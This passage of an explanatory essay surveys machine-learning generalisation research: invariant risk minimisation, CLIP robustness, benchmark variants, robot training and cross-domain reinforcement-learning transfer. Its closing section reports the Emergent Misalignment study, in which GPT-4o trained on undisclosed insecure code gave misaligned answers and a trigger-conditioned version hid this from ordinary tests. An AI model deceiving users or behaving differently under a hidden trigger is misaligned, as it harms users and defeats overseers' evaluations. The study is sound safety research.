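Here R_e is the risk in environment e. Suppose the cow and camel photographs come from two equally large collections. The background matches the animal in 98 per cent of one collection and 92 per cent of the other, or 95 per cent overall, while shape matches in 90 per cent of both. A pasture should therefore make the model 98 per cent confident of a cow in the first collection but 92 per cent confident in the second. No single w is best for both, so the condition rules out the background. It allows shape, which should make the model 90 per cent confident in either collection. The resulting model is five points less accurate on the training collections than one that uses the background, but it is still 90 per cent accurate when the background match is reversed.

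The condition is too hard to enforce exactly in a large network, so in practice developers add a penalty to the loss:

sum over e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ now produces the score itself, and w is a single number that scales it. If scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the model is under- or overconfident there and incurs a penalty. A model that relies on the background and is 95 per cent confident everywhere is underconfident in the first collection and overconfident in the second. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

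This method can fail in several ways. If the background matches the label in 95 per cent of both collections, the method can't distinguish it from a lasting regularity and keeps it. If one collection has blurrier photographs, so that shape matches the label in 85 per cent of it and 95 per cent of the other, the method rejects shape as well. A large network that has fitted every training photograph with high confidence has almost no loss in any collection, so the slopes and the penalty are close to zero whatever cue the network relies on.

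Developers also have to choose λ. If they choose it by accuracy on held-out photographs, they will prefer the model that uses the background, because it scores 95 per cent and the model that ignores the background scores 90. Holding out a whole collection doesn't help, since using the background gives at least 92 per cent accuracy in either one. To choose well, they would need photographs in which the background misleads, but if they had those, they could have trained on them.

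Even with suitable data, finding the right features may take too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies problems in which a few stable features are hidden among others that partly imitate them. In its synthetic tests, 4 of 20 features are stable, so an exhaustive search checks only 4,845 sets. With 40 stable features out of 200, it would have to check more than 10⁴² sets.

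### What happened when researchers compared the remedies

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped invent invariant risk minimisation, built DomainBed in 2020, a common set of tests for methods meant to work in new domains. They found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary way to train a model, did as well as the special methods. Salaudeen and colleagues cite this work and two later studies, from 2021 and 2023, as evidence that no special method consistently beats ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation also failed to beat ordinary training in the 2025 comparison by Vuong and colleagues.

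The special methods could still work. The tests measure average accuracy, which may hardly change when a method helps a small group of cases, and the methods can only be as good as the information developers have for tuning them. A 2026 study, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, illustrates the tuning problem on an image collection called Follicles. When the researchers knew which images contained the misleading cue, they could use validation scores to pick a good model. Even then, models with similar validation scores sometimes differed noticeably in the final test, and some did worse than the uncorrected model. When an automatic method, SpRAy, was used to find the cue, choosing a model by its validation score was little better than picking one at random. SpRAy may have found a different shortcut, but the researchers could not check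 this.

Remedies can work when developers know what should not matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies language models that learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers and might pick up a misleading cue, such as an answer's length. The method adds ties, or pairs of answers that should count as equally good, and selects those expected to reduce reliance on the cue the most. When the researchers reversed the link between the cue and the preferred answer, models trained on selected ties were more accurate than models trained on a larger number of randomly chosen ones. But the experiments used fully or partly controlled data, and the method requires an existing collection of reliable ties.

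## Does training on very broad data remove the limit?

These remedies all try to get more out of a few training domains. Developers now rely much more on pretraining, a first stage of training on very large and varied data. A model trained on pictures of cows on beaches, in cartoons and on milk cartons is less likely to rely on pasture to recognize a cow. A new picture of a cow is also more likely to resemble something in the training data.

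### Size, variety and combinations

Suppose one in ten million images on the web shows a cow in snow at night. A random sample of 1.2 million web images has about an 11 per cent chance of containing one, while a sample of 400 million will contain about 40. Coverage, the extent to which training data contain cases like the test cases, therefore grows with sample size. But a sample of only daytime photographs will never include such an image, however large the sample is.

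Even very broad data can't include every combination of features. If images varied in 20 independent ways, with ten possibilities for each, there would be 10²⁰ kinds of image, and 400 million examples would cover at most one kind in 250 billion. A model that does well on new images must therefore be doing more than matching them to stored ones. It is still unclear how far from its training cases a model can succeed, and whether broader training extends that distance.

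### CLIP on unfamiliar pictures

The best-studied case is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and was trained on 400 million images with the text that accompanied them online. Training adjusts both networks to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its own text, and different lists for an image and another image's text. To classify a picture, a developer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label, and CLIP picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has not been trained on labelled examples for that particular test.

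Most earlier classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared them with CLIP on seven collections of pictures that differ from ImageNet, including sketches, artworks and objects photographed from odd angles. One standard network made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet pictures. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other collections by up to 75 per cent.

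To allow for the link between ordinary and shifted accuracy that Miller and colleagues found, researchers use a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted pictures, and β gives the shifted accuracy of a typical ImageNet model with the same acc₁. In an invented example, a model scores 76 per cent on ImageNet and 68 per cent on the shifted pictures. If ImageNet models that score 76 per cent usually score 50 per cent on the shifted pictures, the model's effective robustness is 18 percentage points.

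CLIP lost most of this advantage when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, but average accuracy on the shifted pictures fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on artworks and similar renditions and 2.8 points on sketches. The classifier had learned something about ImageNet that was of little use elsewhere.

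Pretraining also left large gaps. CLIP read digitally rendered text well, but on the very easy MNIST test it recognised only 88 per cent of handwritten digits, fewer than a simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels. When Radford and colleagues searched the training data, they found almost no images like these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation and instead tries to avoid it, in the hope, which they called naive, that broad training will make all data "effectively in-distribution". *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP also did no better than other models on digitally altered pictures, such as those with added noise or blur.

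### Why CLIP did better

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so its success did not show that broad data were responsible. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes:

- the number of training images
- the distribution they came from
- the use of captions in training
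- the use of written prompts in testing
- the loss function, which compares matching and mismatched pairs

Earlier work had found that training on a random part of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images could not explain effective robustness.

To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

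The next experiment used 15 million captioned photographs from a broader Flickr collection. One model trained on them with the usual CLIP method. The other, which had no language network, trained first on the images alone and then on the roughly one tenth whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet class, with that class as the label. The CLIP model scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on the shifted collections, while the other model scored 35.7 and 18.8. Both had more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Changing the prompts or using similar loss functions on ImageNet made little difference.

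This is good evidence that the source of the images matters much more than the captions. Fang and colleagues go further and credit the greater diversity of the images, which is plausible, but they did not vary diversity separately. The Flickr collection also differs from ImageNet in subject matter and in how people selected the pictures. Their models were much less accurate than OpenAI's, so they could have missed a factor that matters only at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

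### Had CLIP already seen sketches?

ImageNet contains few sketches, so a sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but it may be ordinary for a model trained on the web. Researchers who test both models on sketches could be measuring how well the first transfers to a new kind of image, but only whether the second's training data covered it.

Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in their training data. Across 35 test collections, the median overlap was 2.2 per cent, and removing the copies rarely changed the overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. CLIP's scores therefore probably did not come from memorised test images, but the training data may still have contained thousands of other sketches in a similar style. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders could not check the result because OpenAI did not release the data.

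Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained their own CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. They measured how similar two pictures were by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model produced for them. Their models correctly classified 35 per cent of test sketches with no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69 per cent of those with a near-copy.

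That is only a correlation, since unusual sketches may also be harder to recognize. To test whether close matches mattered, the researchers found the ImageNet picture most similar to each test picture and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. They then trained CLIP again on the remaining images. If close matches explained CLIP's advantage, it should have largely disappeared. Accuracy dropped on some tests but remained high overall, so something else about the web data was helping.

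The deletion removed close matches but not every drawing, so a model could still learn from sketches of other animals what a sketch of a cow might look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by some of the same researchers, addressed this by training CLIP models only on natural photographs, with sketches, paintings and other renditions filtered out. These models did much worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that examples from the test domain explain a significant part of CLIP's performance. The two results are compatible, since CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of the test picture but benefits greatly from having seen other pictures in the same style.

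### When a hard test turns out to be easy

A test can also look out-of-distribution when its data doesn't differ from the training data in any way that affects the model's performance. Li and colleagues showed this for materials science in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025). Researchers in that field often test a model by withholding every material that contains a certain chemical element, or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and assume that the withheld materials are unlike the rest. Li and colleagues set up more than 700 such tests, and even fairly simple models based on decision trees did well on most of them.

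The researchers examined the features that describe each material and found that most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. A compound of an unseen element can have much the same structure and properties as compounds of a neighbouring element. In the tests where models did badly, most of the withheld materials lay outside the covered regions. More training data or longer training made little difference in those tests, and sometimes made the results worse.

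So tests chosen by rule of thumb led to overestimates of how well models generalise and how much they gain from more data. An average over all 700 tests would have hidden this, because the easy tests outnumber the hard ones. The researchers could identify the hard tests only because they had the training data, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial language model.

### The same problem with a new surface

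One way to test a model without access to its training data is to change a familiar task so that it requires the same reasoning but a remembered answer no longer works. Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), with tasks such as arithmetic in base 9. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten. The method is the same, but sums in base 10 are far more common in text on the web. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance on many of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual versions.

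*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school mathematics questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Changing only the numbers generally lowered accuracy, though just slightly for the strongest models. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer caused much larger drops, of up to 65 per cent. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and today's models are far better at mathematics.

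More recent work finds that failures have become rare but still follow patterns. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether a model is right 99.999 per cent of the time or only 99.9. Testing this directly would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000. Kim and colleagues varied the values in school mathematics problems and found that capable models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and gpt-oss-20b, failed systematically on some versions. By concentrating on the versions most prone to failure, they needed up to 156 times fewer answers. When a model repeatedly fails on only one of two versions that require the same steps, its method depends on something other than those steps.

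### Humanity's First Exam

The newest test of this kind is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 elementary questions in text and images. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Models could not search the web or run code.

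On the strict score, a model solves a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in total. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 18 models. It answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt, solved every family when one success was enough, and reached 92.4 per cent on the strict score. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict score, and the weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

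Astra was almost perfectly reliable on most families and unreliable on a few. If it had a 2.2 per cent chance of error on every answer, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time, but its actual score was 92.4 per cent. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern.

The strict score doesn't show how much surface changes to a question matter, because it combines two kinds of inconsistency. For example, one model might always get three variants right and the fourth wrong, while another might get one answer in 16 wrong at random. Both would fail the family, but only the first is sensitive to the change between variants. Comparing how reliably a model answers the same question repeatedly with how reliably it answers across the family would separate the two.

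The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The original questions are therefore simple ones that models had already got wrong, and a model's error rate on everyday simple questions is probably much lower. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, below Astra's single-attempt score, even though an original question stayed in only if at least three of the four raters got it right.

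Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mainly misjudging positions, directions and paths or miscounting objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. This suggests that the models often identify what a question requires but misread the picture. CLIP had trouble counting objects in 2021, and five years of much broader training have not fully solved the problem.

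Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, show a similar gap. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that the accuracy of agents rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while their overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and barely at all on open-ended tasks. With broader training, the share of tasks a model can do seems to rise faster than its occasional failures on those tasks disappear.

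### Robots in homes they have not seen

The effort needed to collect broad training data is easier to see in robotics, because no equivalent of the web exists for physical movements and someone has to record each demonstration. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence tested how much a model could learn from a limited number of demonstrations. The model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements for a wheeled robot with two arms.

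The model learned from about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in around 100 homes. It also learned from recordings of other kinds of robot and from images and text from the web, and these other sources supplied more than 97 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training. The researchers then tested it in kitchens and bedrooms of homes that were not in the training data, on chores such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket.

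The model's performance in new homes generally improved as the number of locations in its training data grew from 3 to 104. With 104 locations, it did about as well on these chores as a version that had also trained on data from the test homes.

A hundred homes is a tiny share of the world's homes, so this result doesn't require a training home that closely resembles each new one. Homes seem to differ in a manageable number of ways that matter to the robot, such as counter height and the type of drawer handle, and 100 homes seem to contain most of them. The other data also helped. Leaving out recordings of other robots made the model considerably worse, even though those robots had different bodies or worked in different places. Leaving out the web data did the most harm when the instruction mentioned an unfamiliar kind of object.

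But π0.5 was doing familiar chores in new places. Its training data included many demonstrations of robots picking up dishes and opening drawers. A robot that can put plates in any sink may still be unable to iron a shirt, which calls for movements it has never practised. Even Gato needed new demonstrations to switch to stacking blocks of different colours. The π0.5 results are strong evidence that a robot can cope with a new setting after varied training, but they show much less about what it would take to teach it a new skill.

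### Coverage or general skill?

Everyone in this debate accepts that broad training works, but they disagree about why. The answer affects what developers should expect from broadening the training data further.

One view is that models improve mainly because their training data covers more of the world. Radford and colleagues described CLIP this way, and the former OpenAI researcher Andrew Ho takes a similar view of language models. If he is right, developers will have to pay for data on each new skill, and models will keep failing on work that nobody has recorded.

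Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that early language models generalised poorly when trained on a narrow selection of text, and that this changed when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning as the range of tasks grows. On this view, developers collect varied tasks to produce a general ability, so they don't need to cover every task a model will later do.

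Broad training data may help only by covering more cases, or it may also produce general skill. These views make different predictions, which can be tested if one can measure the breadth of the training data and the distance between a test case and the nearest training case. On both views, accuracy should fall as that distance grows. If only coverage matters, adding data from unrelated areas will not help on a test case whose distance stays the same. If breadth produces general skill, accuracy at the same distance should rise with breadth, and a model with 1,000 skills should need fewer examples to learn the next one than a model with ten.

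The experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues come close to this design. When they made the nearest LAION images as distant from the tests as the nearest ImageNet images, the models trained on LAION still did well, which is evidence that breadth helps. But they also found that they could delete the images least similar to the tests, about half of a collection of 200 million, without losing accuracy. If every kind of variety built general skill, removing so much of it should have done some harm. The useful images seem to have been related to the test images without being near-copies of them, which suggests that breadth helps when the additional data have something in common with the new task.

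The materials study fits this too, since more data of the same kind did not help with materials far outside the covered region. The study didn't test whether very different data, such as data on liquids or biological molecules, would have helped.

These results depend on how the researchers measured distance. A network may represent two pictures as similar even though they differ in the one respect that matters for the task, and two mathematics problems can use the same method but have no words in common. For a stronger test, researchers would remove an entire subject from the pretraining data, along with everything that teaches its methods under another name. They would then train several models on increasingly broad selections of the remaining data and count how many examples each model needs to learn the missing subject. Academic groups can do this with image models and small language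 models, but only the companies that hold the training data could do it with the largest language models.

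## Does skill trained in one domain carry over to another?

Since 2025, researchers have often run a simpler version of this experiment. They take a pretrained language model, train it further in one domain and test it in others. They don't change the pretraining data, so the results show how a short stage of narrow training affects a model that has already been trained on some material from most subjects.

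### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal cells show the effect of training on performance in the same domain, and the other cells show transfer to different domains.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each copy was trained on 5,000 problems from one domain. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained between the start and end of training.

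| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Other kinds of training improved maths accuracy nearly as much as maths training did. For example, training on logic problems, in which the solver must work out which speakers are lying, raised maths accuracy by 24.2 points. Training on logic raised logic accuracy from 21 to 98 per cent, but no other training got it above 33 per cent. Science training helped maths much more than maths training helped science.

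Every number is positive, but some of the gains may have nothing to do with the subject tested. The science test, GPQA, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. All four copies started between 8 and 11 per cent, probably because they often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. The copies trained on maths and logic finished at 20 and 22 per cent, still worse than guessing, so they may have learned only to give readable answers more often.

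### Which domains gain from others

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They built Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in maths, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and tables. To measure transfer between domains, they trained models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

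Training on other domains raised models' scores in maths, code and science, but hardly raised them on logic, simulation and table tasks. In maths and coding, it helped much more on easy tests than on competition problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on other domains helps in subjects that pretraining covered heavily, and that models need direct training in the rest.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, reported some of the largest gains across domains. They wrote more than 100 programs that generate unlimited problems and trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of problem at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent in algebra and from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent in geometry. Training on algebra or games, however, lowered its accuracy on ARC, Chollet's abstract puzzles, by about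 two points.

The researchers consider this strong evidence that the training develops transferable reasoning. But they report results for only 16 of the 29 possible pairs of different domains. In one of their best results, a model trained on games gained 21.8 points in algebra but made little progress at games, so skill at games probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Drawing out what pretraining stored

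The training method suggests an explanation. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and a program scores them, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage:

A = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem because no answer is better than the rest. Each step therefore strengthens behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally, though many steps may add up to behaviour it never showed before.

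Suppose a pretrained model sometimes guesses the answer immediately and sometimes works step by step. Training on logic problems will reward working step by step. If the model then does this in maths too, its maths score will rise, because it learned the mathematical steps in pretraining. Its score would rise much less in a subject where it never learned the steps. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which even random or incorrect rewards improved the maths scores of Qwen models, which is hard to explain if the rewards were teaching mathematics.

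Researchers can use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, to look for new abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts. Its pass@64 is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution before training. Solving a problem that the original model never solves in any number of attempts would be better evidence of a new skill.

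Cheng and colleagues tested models before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME, a maths competition, their trained 7-billion-parameter model led when given few attempts, but the original version caught up at 64 attempts. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house, training extended the range of puzzles that models of both sizes could solve. So reinforcement learning seems able to teach something new, especially where pretraining gave the model little to draw on. These results also depend on how randomly the model picks its words, so they are not a clean measure of what it can do.

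Models differ in how much existing ability training can draw out. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of about the same size on generated maths problems, then tested them on MATH, a standard benchmark. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points and the Llama model gained 1.1. Many transfer results come from Qwen models, so they may overstate how much other models would gain.

### Learning the subject or learning to answer

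In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which makes it possible to separate some of these effects. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruct version had also learned to follow instructions. After training on two sets of maths problems, the base version's average score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1 to 22.4 per cent, and the instruct version's rose from 20.8 to 25.8 per cent.

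Most of the base version's gain after training on maths came from zebra puzzles, where its score rose from 0.3 to 18.4 per cent. The instruct version's score on these puzzles fell from 31.5 to 24.6 per cent after the same training. The maths training probably taught the base version to follow the puzzles' instructions, which the instruct version could already do. The evidence for transfer is better on problems about who is lying, where the base version improved from 17.9 to 26.4 per cent and the instruct version from 10.1 to 26.9.

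The wording around a question can matter more than its subject. Li and colleagues trained the instruct version on the problems about lying, using one standard prompt. It then solved 73.2 per cent of a set of maths problems with that prompt, but only 1.8 per cent of the same problems with another standard prompt. Anyone who tested it with only the second prompt would have concluded that logic training destroys mathematical ability.

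Studies disagree sharply on whether maths training helps models solve zebra puzzles. Cheng and colleagues tested three other groups' models, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base mainly on maths and science, and none scored above 1 per cent. Their own model, which had trained on such puzzles, scored 39.4 per cent. Li and colleagues found that maths training alone raised the base version's score to around 20 per cent. The two groups used different test puzzles, but a change of prompt could also produce a gap of this size. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt for a base version trained on problems about lying, its zebra puzzle score fell from 30.7 to 0.6 per cent.

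### When training does harm elsewhere

In these studies, training a model in one domain often makes it worse in another, which is called negative transfer. Li and colleagues used several maths sets, including Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on Countdown alone cut the base version's average on two coding tests from 67.5 to 29.6 per cent, while the instruct version lost only 2.3 points. Training the base version on Countdown together with more varied maths limited its loss to 3.2 points.

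Training on the other maths set raised the base version's score on one coding test from 70 to 82 per cent and lowered it on the other from 65 to 39. The effect of maths training on coding therefore depends on the maths problems, the coding test and what the model had learned before. Cheng and colleagues found that difficulty also matters. A model trained on hard maths did better at maths than one trained on a mix of easy and hard problems, but scored 9.2 points lower on an easy coding test.

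In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models those developers had started from. On average, the training had raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

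The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Maths training helped with code, but neither maths nor code helped with a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. Training on general knowledge questions improved the model's maths but made it worse at the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning contains the essential parts of mathematical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that this model had already learned a lot of mathematics, which almost any training could draw out.

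### How new training overwrites old skills

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so changing them for one task can worsen performance on another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at zero. Task A requires w₁ + w₂ to equal 2, and task B requires w₁ to equal −1.

Gradient descent on task A raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). Training on task B then changes only w₁, because w₂ has no effect on that task, and stops at (−1, 1). The sum is now 0, not the 2 that task A requires, so the model has lost everything it learned about task A. In the reverse order, the model ends at (0.5, 1.5), which is right for task A and wrong by 1.5 for task B. The weights (−1, 3) would be right for both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would find them. Training on one task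 at a time misses them because the second stage doesn't penalize errors on the first task.

Yang and colleagues found that training order had similar effects in their 4-billion-parameter model. In a separate set of final tests, a model trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent in science. Further training on maths reduced this to 25.4 per cent, whereas further training on logic or puzzles barely changed it. A model trained on maths first and then science scored 40.8 per cent in science and kept its maths score.

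With three domains, the results were as follows.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

The earlier training seems to have made logic harder to learn. Logic came last, so forgetting can't explain its score of 63.8 per cent. Yang and colleagues don't explain the effects of order in detail, and they used only one small model, so the best orders for other models are unclear. Mixing the domains avoided the worst results. Cheng and colleagues also found that a model trained on all six of their domains generally did as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone.

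### Agents that act over many steps

Narrow training might do more harm to agents, because their mistakes can accumulate over a long task. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four text environments: WebShop (a simulated online shop), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target), ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (similar tasks in a laboratory). The researchers first gave the model enough practice to succeed sometimes in all four, then trained a separate copy in each.

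Training raised success in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points, but success fell in all 12 combinations of training in one environment and testing in another. Training on household tasks lowered success on laboratory tasks from 18 to 10 per cent, even though the two kinds of task are similar. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered success on the laboratory tasks less, to 13 per cent.

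Liu and colleagues found two features that distinguish the less harmful environments. One is the amount of information in each observation, measured by its length in characters. The other is the difficulty of planning, measured by the number of steps in an attempt. Sokoban and SciWorld did the least harm and were fairly high on both measures. The researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive", and it is weak. They had only four environments and chose the features after seeing the results, and three of the four average attempt lengths were between 42 and 44 steps.

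Their next experiment is more convincing. They added irrelevant details to the observations during training, for example that a wall was blue, without changing the task. Combined performance in the other environments improved in all six comparisons, by 6 to 43 per cent in relative terms. But the added details mostly reduced the harm that training did in those environments. For example, Sokoban training lowered success in WebShop from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent without the details, and to 24.8 per cent with them.

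Earlier practice also protected some skills but made others more vulnerable. After the model had practised WebShop by imitating recorded attempts, training on Sokoban cut its WebShop success by 11 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without that practice. But its skill at Sokoban, which the practice had not included, became more vulnerable to later training on WebShop or ALFWorld.

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) found much more positive transfer in agents that see images. Across six kinds of visual problem, training on one kind improved performance on another in 25 of the 30 combinations. They also trained agents on four games and tested each agent on all four. Training on Minesweeper raised an agent's score from almost zero to 45 out of 100 on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes.

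By contrast, training on FrozenLake lowered the score in 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles, from 0.2 to −2.5. Meng and colleagues think the agent had learned a default strategy of cautious, local moves, which is wrong for a game where each move shifts the whole board. This is plausible, and the Breakout agent had a similar problem when its old moves no longer suited a new layout. But they didn't test the explanation, and they don't discuss the larger drop on puzzles after geometry training.

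The two studies of agents started with models of very different ability, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues chose a model that could already do something in every environment, so it had skills to lose. In *Gym-V*, the starting scores on the four games were between 0.2 and 5.5, so there was little to forget and a lot to gain from learning how to take part at all. A transfer matrix measures changes from a starting point, so the same training can look helpful when that point is low and harmful when it is high.

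Predicting whether an agent will succeed may transfer more easily than the skill needed to succeed. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network to predict success from an agent's actions and observations. The network needs a few labelled attempts at each new task, four successes and four failures in the main tests. On unseen tasks, its average AUC was about 0.86 for the model whose attempts it had trained on and 0.80 for other models. Training on attempts by two models raised the average for an unseen third model to 0.84. Gill and colleagues claim that their method generalises to unseen tasks and models, but they don't claim this for unseen benchmarks, where the kind of work and the tools would also differ.

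### From small open models to frontier models

The language models in these experiments are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, and most were trained only briefly in one domain. Companies that build frontier models train them on many domains and rarely publish comparisons with versions that left one out. The small models are therefore the best public evidence about transfer, but they are better evidence of how it works than of how large its effects would be in a frontier model.

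Forgetting comes from sharing weights, so it can happen in a model of any size. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern of which domains gain from others at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models didn't transfer better, since their gains grew more inside the training domains than outside them. Neither result shows what would happen in a model many times larger, and the AIME results show that training can have different effects even within this range.

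The difference in training matters at least as much as the difference in size. A frontier model's training is more like the mixed runs, which avoided most of the harm, than like the training behind a single row of a matrix. The matrices are more relevant to a company that further trains a finished model on its own narrow task.

These results are less informative about Amodei's prediction that reinforcement learning will generalise as the range of tasks grows. Cheng and colleagues' final models, trained on all of Guru, provide a small test. On two benchmarks outside Guru's six domains, the 7-billion-parameter model did no better than the best of the more narrowly trained models. The larger model matched the best of them on a test of following instructions and beat it by 5.5 points on LiveBench, a broad test that includes maths and coding. This is weak support for the prediction, since some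 of LiveBench resembles the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

The studies so far measured skill, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far more widely than its skills. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

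The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When the researchers changed the requests so the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model didn't become misaligned in this way. The misalignment seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving someone. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

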